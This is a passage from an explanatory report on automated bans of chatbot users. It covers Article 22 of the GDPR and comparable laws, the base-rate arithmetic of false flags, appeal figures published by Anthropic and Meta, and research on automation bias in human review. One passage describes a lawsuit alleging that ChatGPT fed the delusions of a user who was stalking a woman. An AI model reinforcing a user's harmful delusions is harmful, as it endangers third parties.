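In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the court ruling requiring X to give full access applied existing law and did not reinterpret it. Van Bruggen also took it to mean that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

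A user can get some of this information even if Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 15 also gives people a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, however important the decision was and whether or not a person made it. Rechtbank Amsterdam treated X's log of actions on Mekić's account as his personal data. The novelist could ask Anthropic for the classification scores it keeps on her flagged chats. A copy of her data might show why she was flagged, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to reconsider the ban.

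### The EU's pending changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new version would permit automated decisions in specified cases, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned that this would make such decisions easier.

Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note, described a compromise that keeps the prohibition. Its *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the May draft, also keeps the rights to human intervention, to give one's side and to contest the decision. But it adds that a company may use software to make a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

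That addition would weaken the novelist's argument that the provider could have asked an employee to decide, but it wouldn't take away her right to have an employee reconsider the decision. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and talks on the final text can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

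### Laws outside the GDPR

Other laws differ most in which decisions they cover. The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Brazil's general data protection law gives people a right to a review. In the United States, California has rules on automated decisions, and Minnesota's privacy law lets people question the results of profiling.

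| Law | Decisions covered | What a person can get | Does a chatbot ban count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act | Those without meaningful human involvement that have a legal or similarly significant effect | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Only if the effect is significant enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
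| Brazil | Solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | A review and information about the criteria | Probably |
| California | Those about finance, housing, education, work or health care | Notice, access to information and, in many cases, a way to opt out | No |
| Minnesota | A similar list, plus insurance, criminal justice and essential goods or services | Reasons, correction of wrong data and a fresh decision if the data were wrong | Probably not |

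The UK law is more permissive than Article 22. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, a company doesn't have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It must still provide the safeguards in the table. Ministers can also make regulations on which decisions count as significant, so they could settle whether chatbot users are covered without waiting for a court.

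Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. But it covers only uses on the Act's high-risk list, which doesn't include ordinary moderation of chats or posts. A novelist could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86 if she lost a job because of a hiring system, but not if she lost her chatbot account.

Brazil's law has the lowest threshold, because a decision only has to affect the user's interests. A ban clearly does, and a hidden restriction might. The user would then have a right to a review, but Brazil removed the requirement for a human reviewer in 2019, so the provider could have one program check another's decision.

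California's rules on significant decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, do not cover the novelist's ban unless it determines her access to one of the listed services. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, also focused on fields such as employment, housing and health care. In Minnesota, she could try to argue that a chatbot is an essential service, but that would be difficult while she can easily switch to a competitor. Even if she succeeded, she would have a right to a fresh decision only if the provider had used inaccurate data.

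### Whether losing a chatbot account is significant

The CJEU hasn't decided whether a chatbot ban is significant enough for Article 22. Rechtbank Amsterdam has judged significance using guidelines from European data protection regulators. The test is whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a long or permanent effect on them, or, in the most extreme cases, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

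A permanent ban fits that description fairly well. The novelist may lose her drafts and a tool she uses for work, whereas Mekić's restriction lasted five days and removed none of his posts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU also treated Article 22 as relevant when a customer was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month, less than many chatbot subscriptions. But the court was explaining what information the customer could get, and did not decide how serious a refusal must be for Article 22 to apply.

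She could also argue that the ban has a legal effect, in which case it wouldn't need to be "similarly" significant. Closing her account ends a contract, and the regulators' guidelines list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. Uber's drivers made a similar argument about the end of their relationship with the company. The wording of the SCHUFA ruling, which Michalsons reproduces, also mentions a score used to "terminate a contractual relationship".

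A provider would answer that this reading is too broad. If ending any contract were enough, Article 22 would cover the automatic cancellation of a game or newsletter subscription. The GDPR's own examples, the refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment, are more serious. The guidelines also don't bind courts.

The provider could also argue that the Dutch cases differ from the novelist's. Uber's drivers lost income, and Mekić lost visibility he needed for his work. The novelist can write without a chatbot or use another one, and if she can download her drafts, she loses less. She would probably need evidence of how the ban harmed her. In 2021, a Dutch court rejected a claim about how Uber's software matched drivers with passengers because the drivers hadn't adequately explained why the effect was significant, according to EU Law Analysis (2021). *Leg het me nog één keer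 uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the appeals court granted most of the drivers' requests for information two years later, which makes the 2021 ruling a weak precedent.

The argument from the contract seems strongest for a paying subscriber. The argument from practical harm seems strongest for someone who relies on the account for work, and is weak for someone who opened a free account yesterday. But a provider usually can't tell how much a user will lose, and it has to comply with Article 22 before the user objects. Offering human review on request after any automated permanent ban would therefore be safer than waiting for a court to decide which users were entitled to it.

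## How often flags are wrong, and what appeal figures show

Much of the disagreement over appeals depends on how many people providers flag by mistake, and the published figures don't settle this. A right to human review costs a lot and helps few people if mistakes are rare, but if they are common, many people are losing accounts for no good reason.

### A rare threat in 100 million messages

Suppose people send a chatbot 100 million messages in a day, and 1 in 100,000 comes from someone who intends to hurt another person. A classifier flags 99% of those messages and 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 990 of the 1,000 real threats and about 100,000 harmless messages, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

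At two minutes a flag, reviewers would need about 3,370 hours to read one day's flags, which would take more than 420 people working eight hours each. They would spend about 33 of those hours on real threats.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a formula for how selective a flag has to be. Pollanen developed it for tools that US courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a tool is to flag a real case than a harmless one. If a share π of cases are real, at least a share α of flags will be right only if:

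likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

For half the flags to be right when 1 message in 100,000 is a threat, the share of threats flagged has to be about 100,000 times the share of harmless messages flagged. The classifier in the example has a ratio of 990 (99% divided by 0.1%). To reach the required ratio, it would have to wrongly flag only one harmless message in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000. Violence among defendants is much more common, and at a rate of 3% the required ratio is only about 32, but Pollanen estimates that current court tools reach only 2 to 6.

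Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it leaves the messages in the same order. A second check with more information can help a lot. Suppose another tool reads the whole conversation, keeps 99% of the real threats and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. That would leave about 980 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, so roughly half would be right. This works only if the two tools make different mistakes.

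Counting a user's earlier flags as evidence can make new flags less reliable for some groups. Pollanen proves, for a simplified model, that if close policing puts more risk markers on the records of innocent people in one of two groups, flags on that group will be less reliable even if both groups are equally dangerous. The dialect speakers in the earlier example get ten times as many wrong flags per message as other users, so they would soon look like repeat offenders.

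### Error rates from tests and samples

Published tests help show whether a false positive rate of 0.1% is realistic. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial tool that screens messages for scams, bullying and other harms. On English text, it flagged 85% to 94% of harmful messages, depending on the type of harm, and up to 4.3% of harmless ones. The highest false positive rate was for social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). If 1% of messages were harmful, about 18% of the flags in that category would be correct, or 8% on Tuzhykov's more cautious calculation.

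Tuzhykov made the harmless messages difficult on purpose. Some were harmful messages with only the harmful part edited out, and these caused 10 of the tool's 18 false positives across all languages. The tool flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages. Ordinary traffic would probably produce a lower false positive rate, but the novelist's question about poison is a harmless message that looks like a harmful one. Confirming a rate of 0.1% or lower with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 harmless messages with no wrong flags.

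All the messages were synthetic, and a software company commissioned the test. When Tuzhykov ran the same messages three times, the tool changed its decision at least once on 3.2% of them. Whatever the true error rate is, a provider that handled appeals by rerunning the same tool would reverse some decisions by chance.

Social media offers better evidence from real use. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of the company's actions against posts on Facebook, and 92% on Instagram, were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta calls this measure precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers re-examine samples of these posts, and a third reviewer decides if two disagree. The result doesn't depend on who appeals, but it does rely on Meta's reviewers to check Meta's own decisions.

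Error rates depend heavily on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described the same mistakes as about one in ten removals and as fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Both figures can be true, but only the first measures how likely a removal is to be a mistake.

A high overall precision rate can also hide a low rate for one type of content. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so Meta measures precision separately for each. If Meta were right about 95% of 300 million spam removals but only 60% of 10 million violence removals, overall precision would still be 94%. A half-yearly average could just as easily hide a short-lived problem, such as a bug that, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), more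 than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

Meta's samples suggest that roughly one removal in ten is wrong, yet Facebook and Instagram reversed their original action in about 36% of the complaints they decided in the EU in the second half of 2025. The two figures cover different places and actions, but the gap is consistent with people being more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

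### Anthropic's appeal figures

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) received 398,000 appeals against its 11.4 million bans and overturned 42,000. It has published the same three counts since the second half of 2024:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
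| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose almost eightfold, but the number of bans overturned rose about 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded at the earlier rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans. The totals don't show whether the success rate rose because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of accounts.

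The rows may cover different kinds of ban. Anthropic named only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban in its reports on late 2024 and early 2025 (both Anthropic, 2025). In the following report (Anthropic, 2026), it added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

The 10.6% may also understate the overturn rate, because it is a share of the appeals Anthropic received, including any it hadn't yet decided. If Anthropic had decided only half of them by the end of June, the overturn rate would be 21%. Slow replies can hide mistakes at any provider. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying user said their appeal had received no response. If the ban was a mistake, it wouldn't appear among the overturns until someone answered the appeal.

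### Why neither percentage is the error rate

Anthropic's appeal figures do not establish how many of its bans were wrong. Appeals overturned 0.37% of all bans, but that is the error rate only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. The success rate among appeals was 10.6%, which would apply to all bans only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned. The lower figure implies 42,000 wrongful bans and the higher one about 1.2 million.

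Very different error rates can produce the same published totals. Both columns below are hypothetical, and both add up to 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturns:

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongful bans | 50,000 | 1,140,000 |
| Share of all bans | 0.44% | 10% |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 45,000 | 57,000 |
| Of those, users who win | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Appeals from correctly banned users | 353,000 | 341,000 |

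The share of wrongly banned users who appeal is 90% in the left column and 5% in the right. The 90% figure is hard to believe, since many people have lost only a free account. If most of the overturned bans were mistakes, the true number of wrongful bans is probably well above 50,000, but the totals don't show how far above.

It isn't clear whether the 10.6% success rate for appeals is higher or lower than the error rate. People who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, which would raise the success rate. But someone running thousands of fake accounts can automate hopeless appeals, which would lower it.

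The larger problem for the novelist is that many bans have nothing to do with speech. Suppose 5% of the 11.4 million bans were over what people wrote, and half of the overturned bans were among them. Anthropic would then have reversed 3.7% of its speech bans, ten times the overall rate. If almost all the overturned bans were for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported region, the rate for speech could be close to zero.

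Anthropic also judges the appeals against its own bans. If its reviewers granted fewer appeals, the figures would look better even if the bans were no more accurate. The figures cover only bans, so they leave out people whose flags led instead to a refusal, a warning or a weaker model.

### A minimum instead of an estimate

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, suggests a more modest use for appeal figures. It treats successful appeals as a minimum number of wrongful removals, because the platform has conceded each one. The count remains a valid minimum even though people who appeal are unusual, and it is simply lower if fewer people appeal.

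Suppose a platform promised in advance that no more than 3% of its removals would be wrong. It then made a million removals and reversed 47,000 of them, or 4.7%. It missed its target, whatever the truth about the other 953,000. Some reversals may not be real concessions, for instance if the platform restored a post out of goodwill. If ε is the share of reversals like this, then:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

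The platform still missed its target unless ε is more than about 36%. The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Each reversal belongs to one of the million removals, and the platform counts it only once.
- The second reviewer saw the same evidence and applied the same policy and standard as in the original decision.
- Apart from the share ε, each reversal means that the original decision was wrong by the platform's own standard.
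- The platform set the target before it knew the results, and the target applies to this particular group of removals.

Applied to Anthropic, the method would give a minimum error rate of 0.37% for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's report states no accuracy target, but that rate would break a promise of 99.9% accuracy unless about 73% of the successful appeals were undeserved. The report also doesn't give dates for the overturned bans. If 10,000 of them were from 2025, the minimum would fall to 0.28%.

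The assumption about evidence excludes some of the mistakes that matter most to users. If a provider restores the novelist's account because she sent her draft chapter, Agarwal and colleagues would call that a new decision on new evidence. This makes sense for checking whether a company applied its rules consistently to what it could see. But one of the main reasons to have appeals is to find context the company couldn't see, so a provider should count those reversals separately rather than leave them out.

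This method can show that the error rate is high, but not that it is low. Penalties that nobody can appeal, such as hidden restrictions, never add to the minimum. Comparing the minimum with an audit of randomly chosen removals doesn't solve this. The comparison can expose a fault in the audit or the counting, for example if the audit found that at most 3% of removals were wrong while successful appeals already came to 4%. But it wouldn't show that moderation had got worse, because a sound audit would then report a higher error rate, which would still be consistent with the minimum.

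The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy, and the official template asks for precision, recall (the share of violations the tool catches) and the method used. But the rules don't define "accuracy" or set a target for it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned. By that definition, Anthropic's bans would be 99.6% accurate, and they would be 100% accurate if the company granted no appeals.

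OpenAI gave no error rate in the accuracy and error section of its 2024 report. It said a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test but didn't give the starting score, so readers can't tell how many of the model's flags were wrong.

### Cases without an agreed answer

All these calculations assume that each flag is either right or wrong. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million moderator actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case, defined as one where at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same post or comment.

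Many of these disputes had a fairly clear answer. In one ordinary false positive, a bot removed a comment because a racism filter caught the word "europoor", and a human restored it. In another, a bot enforcing a ban on transgender topics searched for "tren" and found it in "entrenched".

Disagreements between humans are harder to call errors, and it is unclear how common they are. Alipour and colleagues give two figures and do not reconcile them. In the first, 54% of disputed actions were in cases that involved only humans, which would be about 7% of all moderation. In the second, only 8% of disputed cases began and ended with a human, which would be about 1%. The true level of disagreement could be higher than either, because a dispute appears in the records only if a second moderator steps in.

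Disputes were most common over rules that depended on the user's intent, such as those against trolling. Rules about formatting caused very few. Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to predict the final decision from the comment and the community's rules. The best model did barely better than guessing on disputes between humans. The models were weaker than today's best and didn't see the surrounding conversation, so this is only modest evidence that no model could predict these decisions well.

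The communities were mostly political, their moderators were volunteers, and the data end in November 2022. Trained reviewers with a detailed rulebook might agree more often. But violence and crime fiction also raise questions of intent, so competent reviewers would probably still disagree about some flags on chatbot users. In those cases, a successful appeal may mean only that the user got a different reviewer. A provider could reasonably decide to warn a user rather than ban her when two trained people disagree about whether her message broke a rule.

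### Figures that would settle the dispute

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 child safety reports for the first half of 2026, along with requests from governments, but no number of bans or appeals. It links to separate EU reports, which cover complaints. Anthropic's totals are more useful, but they combine too many kinds of ban. To show how often they wrongly flag people for what they write, providers would have to publish:

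- the number of flags and what followed, from refusals to police referrals;
- bans, decided appeals and overturns for each type of violation, with speech separate from fake accounts and unsupported regions;
- overturns matched to the period in which the ban took place;
- the reason each appeal succeeded, such as a misreading, new evidence or goodwill;
- the error rate in a random sample of flags and bans, by type of violation and language, and how often the reviewers disagreed;
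- a target for that error rate, set in advance.

The random sample is the most important item, and it would be cheap. If about 5% of speech bans are wrong, a provider could measure that rate to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, by reviewing about 1,800 randomly chosen bans. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every case, the work would take about 900 hours and cost about $27,000 at $30 an hour.

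Reviewers who saw only the flagged conversation might still mistake a novelist writing about a poisoning for someone planning one. The provider could therefore invite all 1,800 users to explain what they were doing. Some wouldn't reply, but the answers would be much more representative than ordinary appeals because the provider had chosen the users at random.

Random sampling works much less well for estimating how many threats the classifier misses. In the example of 100 million messages, only 10 threats go unflagged, so a random sample of a million unflagged messages would probably contain none of them. A provider would instead have to test the classifier on prepared examples, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely those examples resembled real threats.

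## Whether human review corrects the machine's mistakes

A right to human review helps the novelist only if reviewers notice when the classifier is wrong. She gains little if they mostly repeat its decisions, and appeals can add mistakes if reviewers overrule decisions that were correct. Research on people who supervise automated decisions gives some reason to worry about both problems.

### How well people check machines

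Automation bias, the excessive trust in computers that Citron warned about, can lead a reviewer to uphold the novelist's ban even though her earlier chats plainly describe the plot of a novel. It can also lead a reviewer to miss a real danger because the system raised no alert.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects evidence of how often human reviewers fail to correct a machine's mistakes. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate, although nobody had told the officers they must follow the system. If 20 in every 100 matches had been right, the officers would have judged about 60 correct.

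Judges often err by overriding the machine's recommendations. In several parts of the United States, they see a score estimating a defendant's risk before deciding on release. They frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In experiments that Green cites, people relied on inaccurate recommendations and discounted accurate ones.

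Some obvious remedies don't work well. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations did not help people use them better, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight than other considerations. A high violence score beside the novelist's question could likewise make a reviewer focus on danger and pay too little attention to the plot.

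These findings may not apply fully to appeals over speech. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime, but a reviewer can open the draft chapter and see whether Martin is in it. However, the London officers could compare two faces and still did badly. In a more encouraging case, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect.

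Even some critics of automated decisions doubt that human review is a good remedy. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think algorithms are not ready for the moral side of decisions about people, but also conclude that humans often review algorithms' output badly.

### Human oversight as an excuse

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that such rules can do harm because they make a flawed tool look safe enough to use. They also shift the blame for its mistakes from the officials who chose the tool to the employee who checks it.

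Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the people who had used it, and the police department disciplined two officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

A chatbot provider could make a similar excuse for the classifier in the earlier example of 100 million messages, where only about 1% of flags were correct. It could say that a person reads every flag before a ban, but someone who has just dismissed 99 false alarms may well dismiss the real threat too. Green recommends either improving a tool that needs constant correction or no longer using it.

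Some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. Green thinks this is the wrong test, because frequent disagreement doesn't make a bad tool good. And if a classifier were right 99% of the time, a reviewer who had to overrule one ban in ten would mostly be reversing correct bans.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and get public approval before using the algorithm. A chatbot provider could meet the first requirement by adding conversations with known answers to the review queue and publishing how many its staff judged correctly. The public approval requirement is harder to apply to a private company such as OpenAI, whose classifiers aren't put to a public vote.

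Green's argument is strongest against a company that uses reviewers to justify a poor classifier, and weaker against appeals. Green points out that appeals are slow and that the person harmed has to request them, but a banned novelist would be worse off without one.

### Language models compared with moderators

Human reviewers may be imperfect and still better than software, so their value depends on how good the software is. In July 2026, a Meta spokesman said the company's newest tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). The Financial Times reported that language models already handle half of the review requests that once went to people, and Meta aims for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks on some types of content by the end of the year (heise online's *Meta increasingly relies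 on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*).

A 13% reduction is hard to interpret without the staff's error rate. If staff get 10% of decisions wrong, the new tools get 8.7% wrong. The number of people affected could still rise, because cheaper tools let a company make more decisions. Staff would make 100,000 mistakes in a million decisions, while the tools would make 174,000 in two million.

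Like Meta's overall precision rate, the 13% average may hide poor results on some content, such as threats in crime fiction. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes early tests on adult sexual solicitation in which AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Detecting solicitation is a different task from deciding whether Martin is a real person.

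Meta tests the tools by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a "mistake" may mean a disagreement with those reviewers about the same post. That would miss any case in which the reviewers agreed with the tool but would have changed their minds after reading the user's explanation. Some Meta employees think the company lacks adequate measures of the models' performance and say the models have blocked harmless content. Meta rejects the criticism. The 13% figure comes from tests since March, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

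Press reports describe individual cases that these figures leave out, though they can't show how common such cases are. Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, lost their accounts in March over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. After hackers took over her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and complained to a regulator, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened.

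Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new tools. But Meta didn't explain in its reply why the appeals failed. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) relays a later case from Toronto, where Jasmine Ault lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September. Meta closed her appeal within minutes. She then paid $14.99 for enhanced support and got another chatbot. Meta hasn't said which rule she allegedly broke, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban was a mistake.

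Meta's March announcement says that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but The Next Web reports that users' appeals go to "more AI". Both could be accurate if software rejects most appeals and people decide only the rest. Meta's announcement doesn't include the share of account appeals that a person reads or the time spent on each, figures that would show how much human review users get.

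### Restoring the wrong account

Reviewers can also make mistakes in the user's favour. Suppose 1,000 banned users appeal, and 100 of them did nothing wrong. Suppose also that reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly among both the justified and the wrongful bans. They lift 90 of the 100 wrongful bans, but they also lift 90 of the 900 justified ones. Ten people are still wrongly banned and 90 are wrongly restored, so there are 100 mistakes, the same number as before the appeals.

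If a share w of the appealed bans are wrong, and reviewers make mistakes at the same rate e whether the ban was right or wrong, appeals change the share of mistakes from w to e. Appeals therefore reduce mistakes only if e is smaller than w. As the classifier improves, fewer of the appealed bans are wrong, so reviewers have to be more accurate for appeals to help.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives a similar example about school grades in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*. If most of the parents who appeal are wealthy and their children deserved their low grades, lenient reviewers could make the grades less accurate overall.

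Counting all mistakes equally is crude. Restoring a spammer's account usually does less harm than taking away a year of the novelist's drafts, but restoring the account of someone who is planning violence could do far more harm.

OpenAI may have made a serious mistake when it restored a ChatGPT account it had banned. In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued the company in California, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of an ex-boyfriend who was stalking her. According to Doe's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI deactivated his account around 28 August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban the same day "after carefully reviewing" the account. A day later, it told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access and restored it. In *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), Doe swore to the same sequence, which she knew from emails he had copied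 to her.

The complaint says that a human member of OpenAI's safety team restored the account, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* repeats the claim, though the emails quoted in the complaint don't identify the person or confirm that there was one. Doe also says the reviewer had access to chats with titles such as "Violence list expansion". But she knows of that title from a screenshot the account holder sent around 25 September, so the chat may not have existed in August.

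In November, Doe told OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. On 13 April, a judge ordered that his ChatGPT accounts stay suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. OpenAI said the order might affect his First Amendment rights. The order did not settle whether OpenAI should have restored the account in August.

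OpenAI gave opposite answers on consecutive days, so at least one was wrong. The user's arrest doesn't show which one. He could have been a danger to Doe without seeking help with weapons of mass destruction, and a reviewer who considered only that accusation might have been right to reject it. A narrow review can correct a false flag and still let a dangerous person back on the service. After a flag this serious, a provider should check the account for other threats before reopening it, even though this means reading more of the user's private chats.

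Doe also had no part in the appeal. Someone named as a target usually can't object to a restoration because she doesn't know about it. A provider could partly make up for this by reopening the case whenever someone reports a recently restored user.

### Whether users find human review fairer

People might value a human reviewer even if that person is no more accurate than software. They often regard algorithmic decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and some find it dehumanizing to have an algorithm judge them. They tend to forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

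But offering an appeal may not be enough to make a system seem fair. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on how people experience contesting a moderation decision. Compared with having no appeal, none of the appeal designs they tested made participants feel more in control or consider the system fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. Some participants also objected to the use of automation or to inconsistent enforcement, which an appeal in one case can't fix.

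A follow-up, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), asked users to help design better ways to contest decisions. The users' proposals included more compassion. The paper begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended while it required people to use their real names. A human reviewer with a narrow idea of what a real name looks like could have made the same mistake as software.

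Following public preferences can also make decisions worse. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who took over the search found defective pipes at a much lower rate.

Some users would rather deal with a machine. Huq cites people who found an automated therapist easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Someone banned over messages about her own suicidal thoughts might feel the same about an appeal. A provider could let her choose an automated review first and ask for a person only if that review doesn't lift the ban.

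### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to consider the user's evidence. At 250 words a minute, the novelist's 5,000-word chapter takes 20 minutes to read, longer than the 15 minutes assumed for a whole appeal in earlier examples. A reviewer could search the chapter for Martin and read only the relevant scene, but even that would take more than 30 seconds.

Context matters as much. Without her earlier chats and her explanation, the reviewer has only the question that misled the classifier.

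The reviewer must also be free to reverse the decision, without a manager who treats every reversal as a failure. Green's evidence shows that this freedom isn't enough, since the judges who overrode risk scores had plenty of it. Reviewers also need to learn which of their past decisions were wrong, or they can't improve.

A company can easily have a second employee review a decision independently of the first employee, but it is harder to make one model's review independent of another's. Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, according to heise online. Such a model could repeat those reviewers' habits, and as people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to use in correcting it.

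Finally, a reviewer should form a view before seeing the machine's output. Green cites experiments in which people made better final decisions when they were asked for a preliminary decision first. The novelist's reviewer could read the conversation and record whether it broke a rule before seeing the classifier's score.

Hiding the classifier's verdict from reviewers is hard on appeal because everyone in the queue has already been banned. A provider could mix in test conversations that no classifier flagged, so that being in the queue would no longer reveal the verdict. It could write these conversations itself to avoid exposing other users' chats. It could also measure how much the classifier's score influences reviewers by showing it to a randomly chosen half of them before they judge each conversation.

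### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The tool making the decision must not rely on flawed training data, must meet its industry's performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly. They call a score calibrated if, for example, 70% of the messages it rates as 70% likely to be dangerous are dangerous.

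Huq considers four arguments for a human decision and finds that none justifies a general right:

- Humans may be more accurate, but often they aren't.
- People want to take part and hear reasons, but a human decision isn't always necessary for that.
- Machines may treat people as members of a group, but they can use evidence about individuals, and humans also generalise.
- Machine decisions may give governments and companies too much power, but scattered individuals who invoke a right are unlikely to change that.

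Huq also points out that people already shape a machine's decisions when they choose its data and goals. The disagreement is therefore about when humans should take part. In the dialect example, involving humans early would help far more people.

Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to machines, complicates the case for human review. Huq found no strong evidence of it in machine learning by 2020, but Green's later review cites experiments in which people misjudged algorithmic predictions. Those experiments give reason to be cautious about trusting either the machines or the people who check them.

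Huq's proposal covers only decisions by the state, not those by private companies that flag speech. It also excludes decisions with an ethical element, for which Huq considers machines unsuitable. People would therefore still decide whether a scene glorifies violence or whether cruelty in a chat serves a purpose. Language models have improved greatly since 2020 and may now apply a written policy on such questions more consistently than staff do, though that doesn't help a user whose case the policy's writers never considered.

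A well-calibrated classifier doesn't help the novelist if she is one of its few mistakes, and neither does a good audit result. She needs a person or a model to consider the chapter that the classifier wasn't given. If a language model given that chapter corrected more wrongful bans than human reviewers did, without restoring more dangerous users, requiring human review would keep more innocent people locked out. Meta's 13% figure doesn't establish that models do better, because it measures how well the tools enforce rules, not how well they assess an appeal with new evidence.

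## When a flag is passed to the police

No appeal can undo a police referral, and warning the user beforehand could be dangerous. Users, and anyone they threaten, therefore depend on the judgement of a few people at the company. In the cases now public, OpenAI did not report someone who later committed a mass shooting, and Anthropic reportedly told police about a threat from a man who said to them that he had been joking.

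### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

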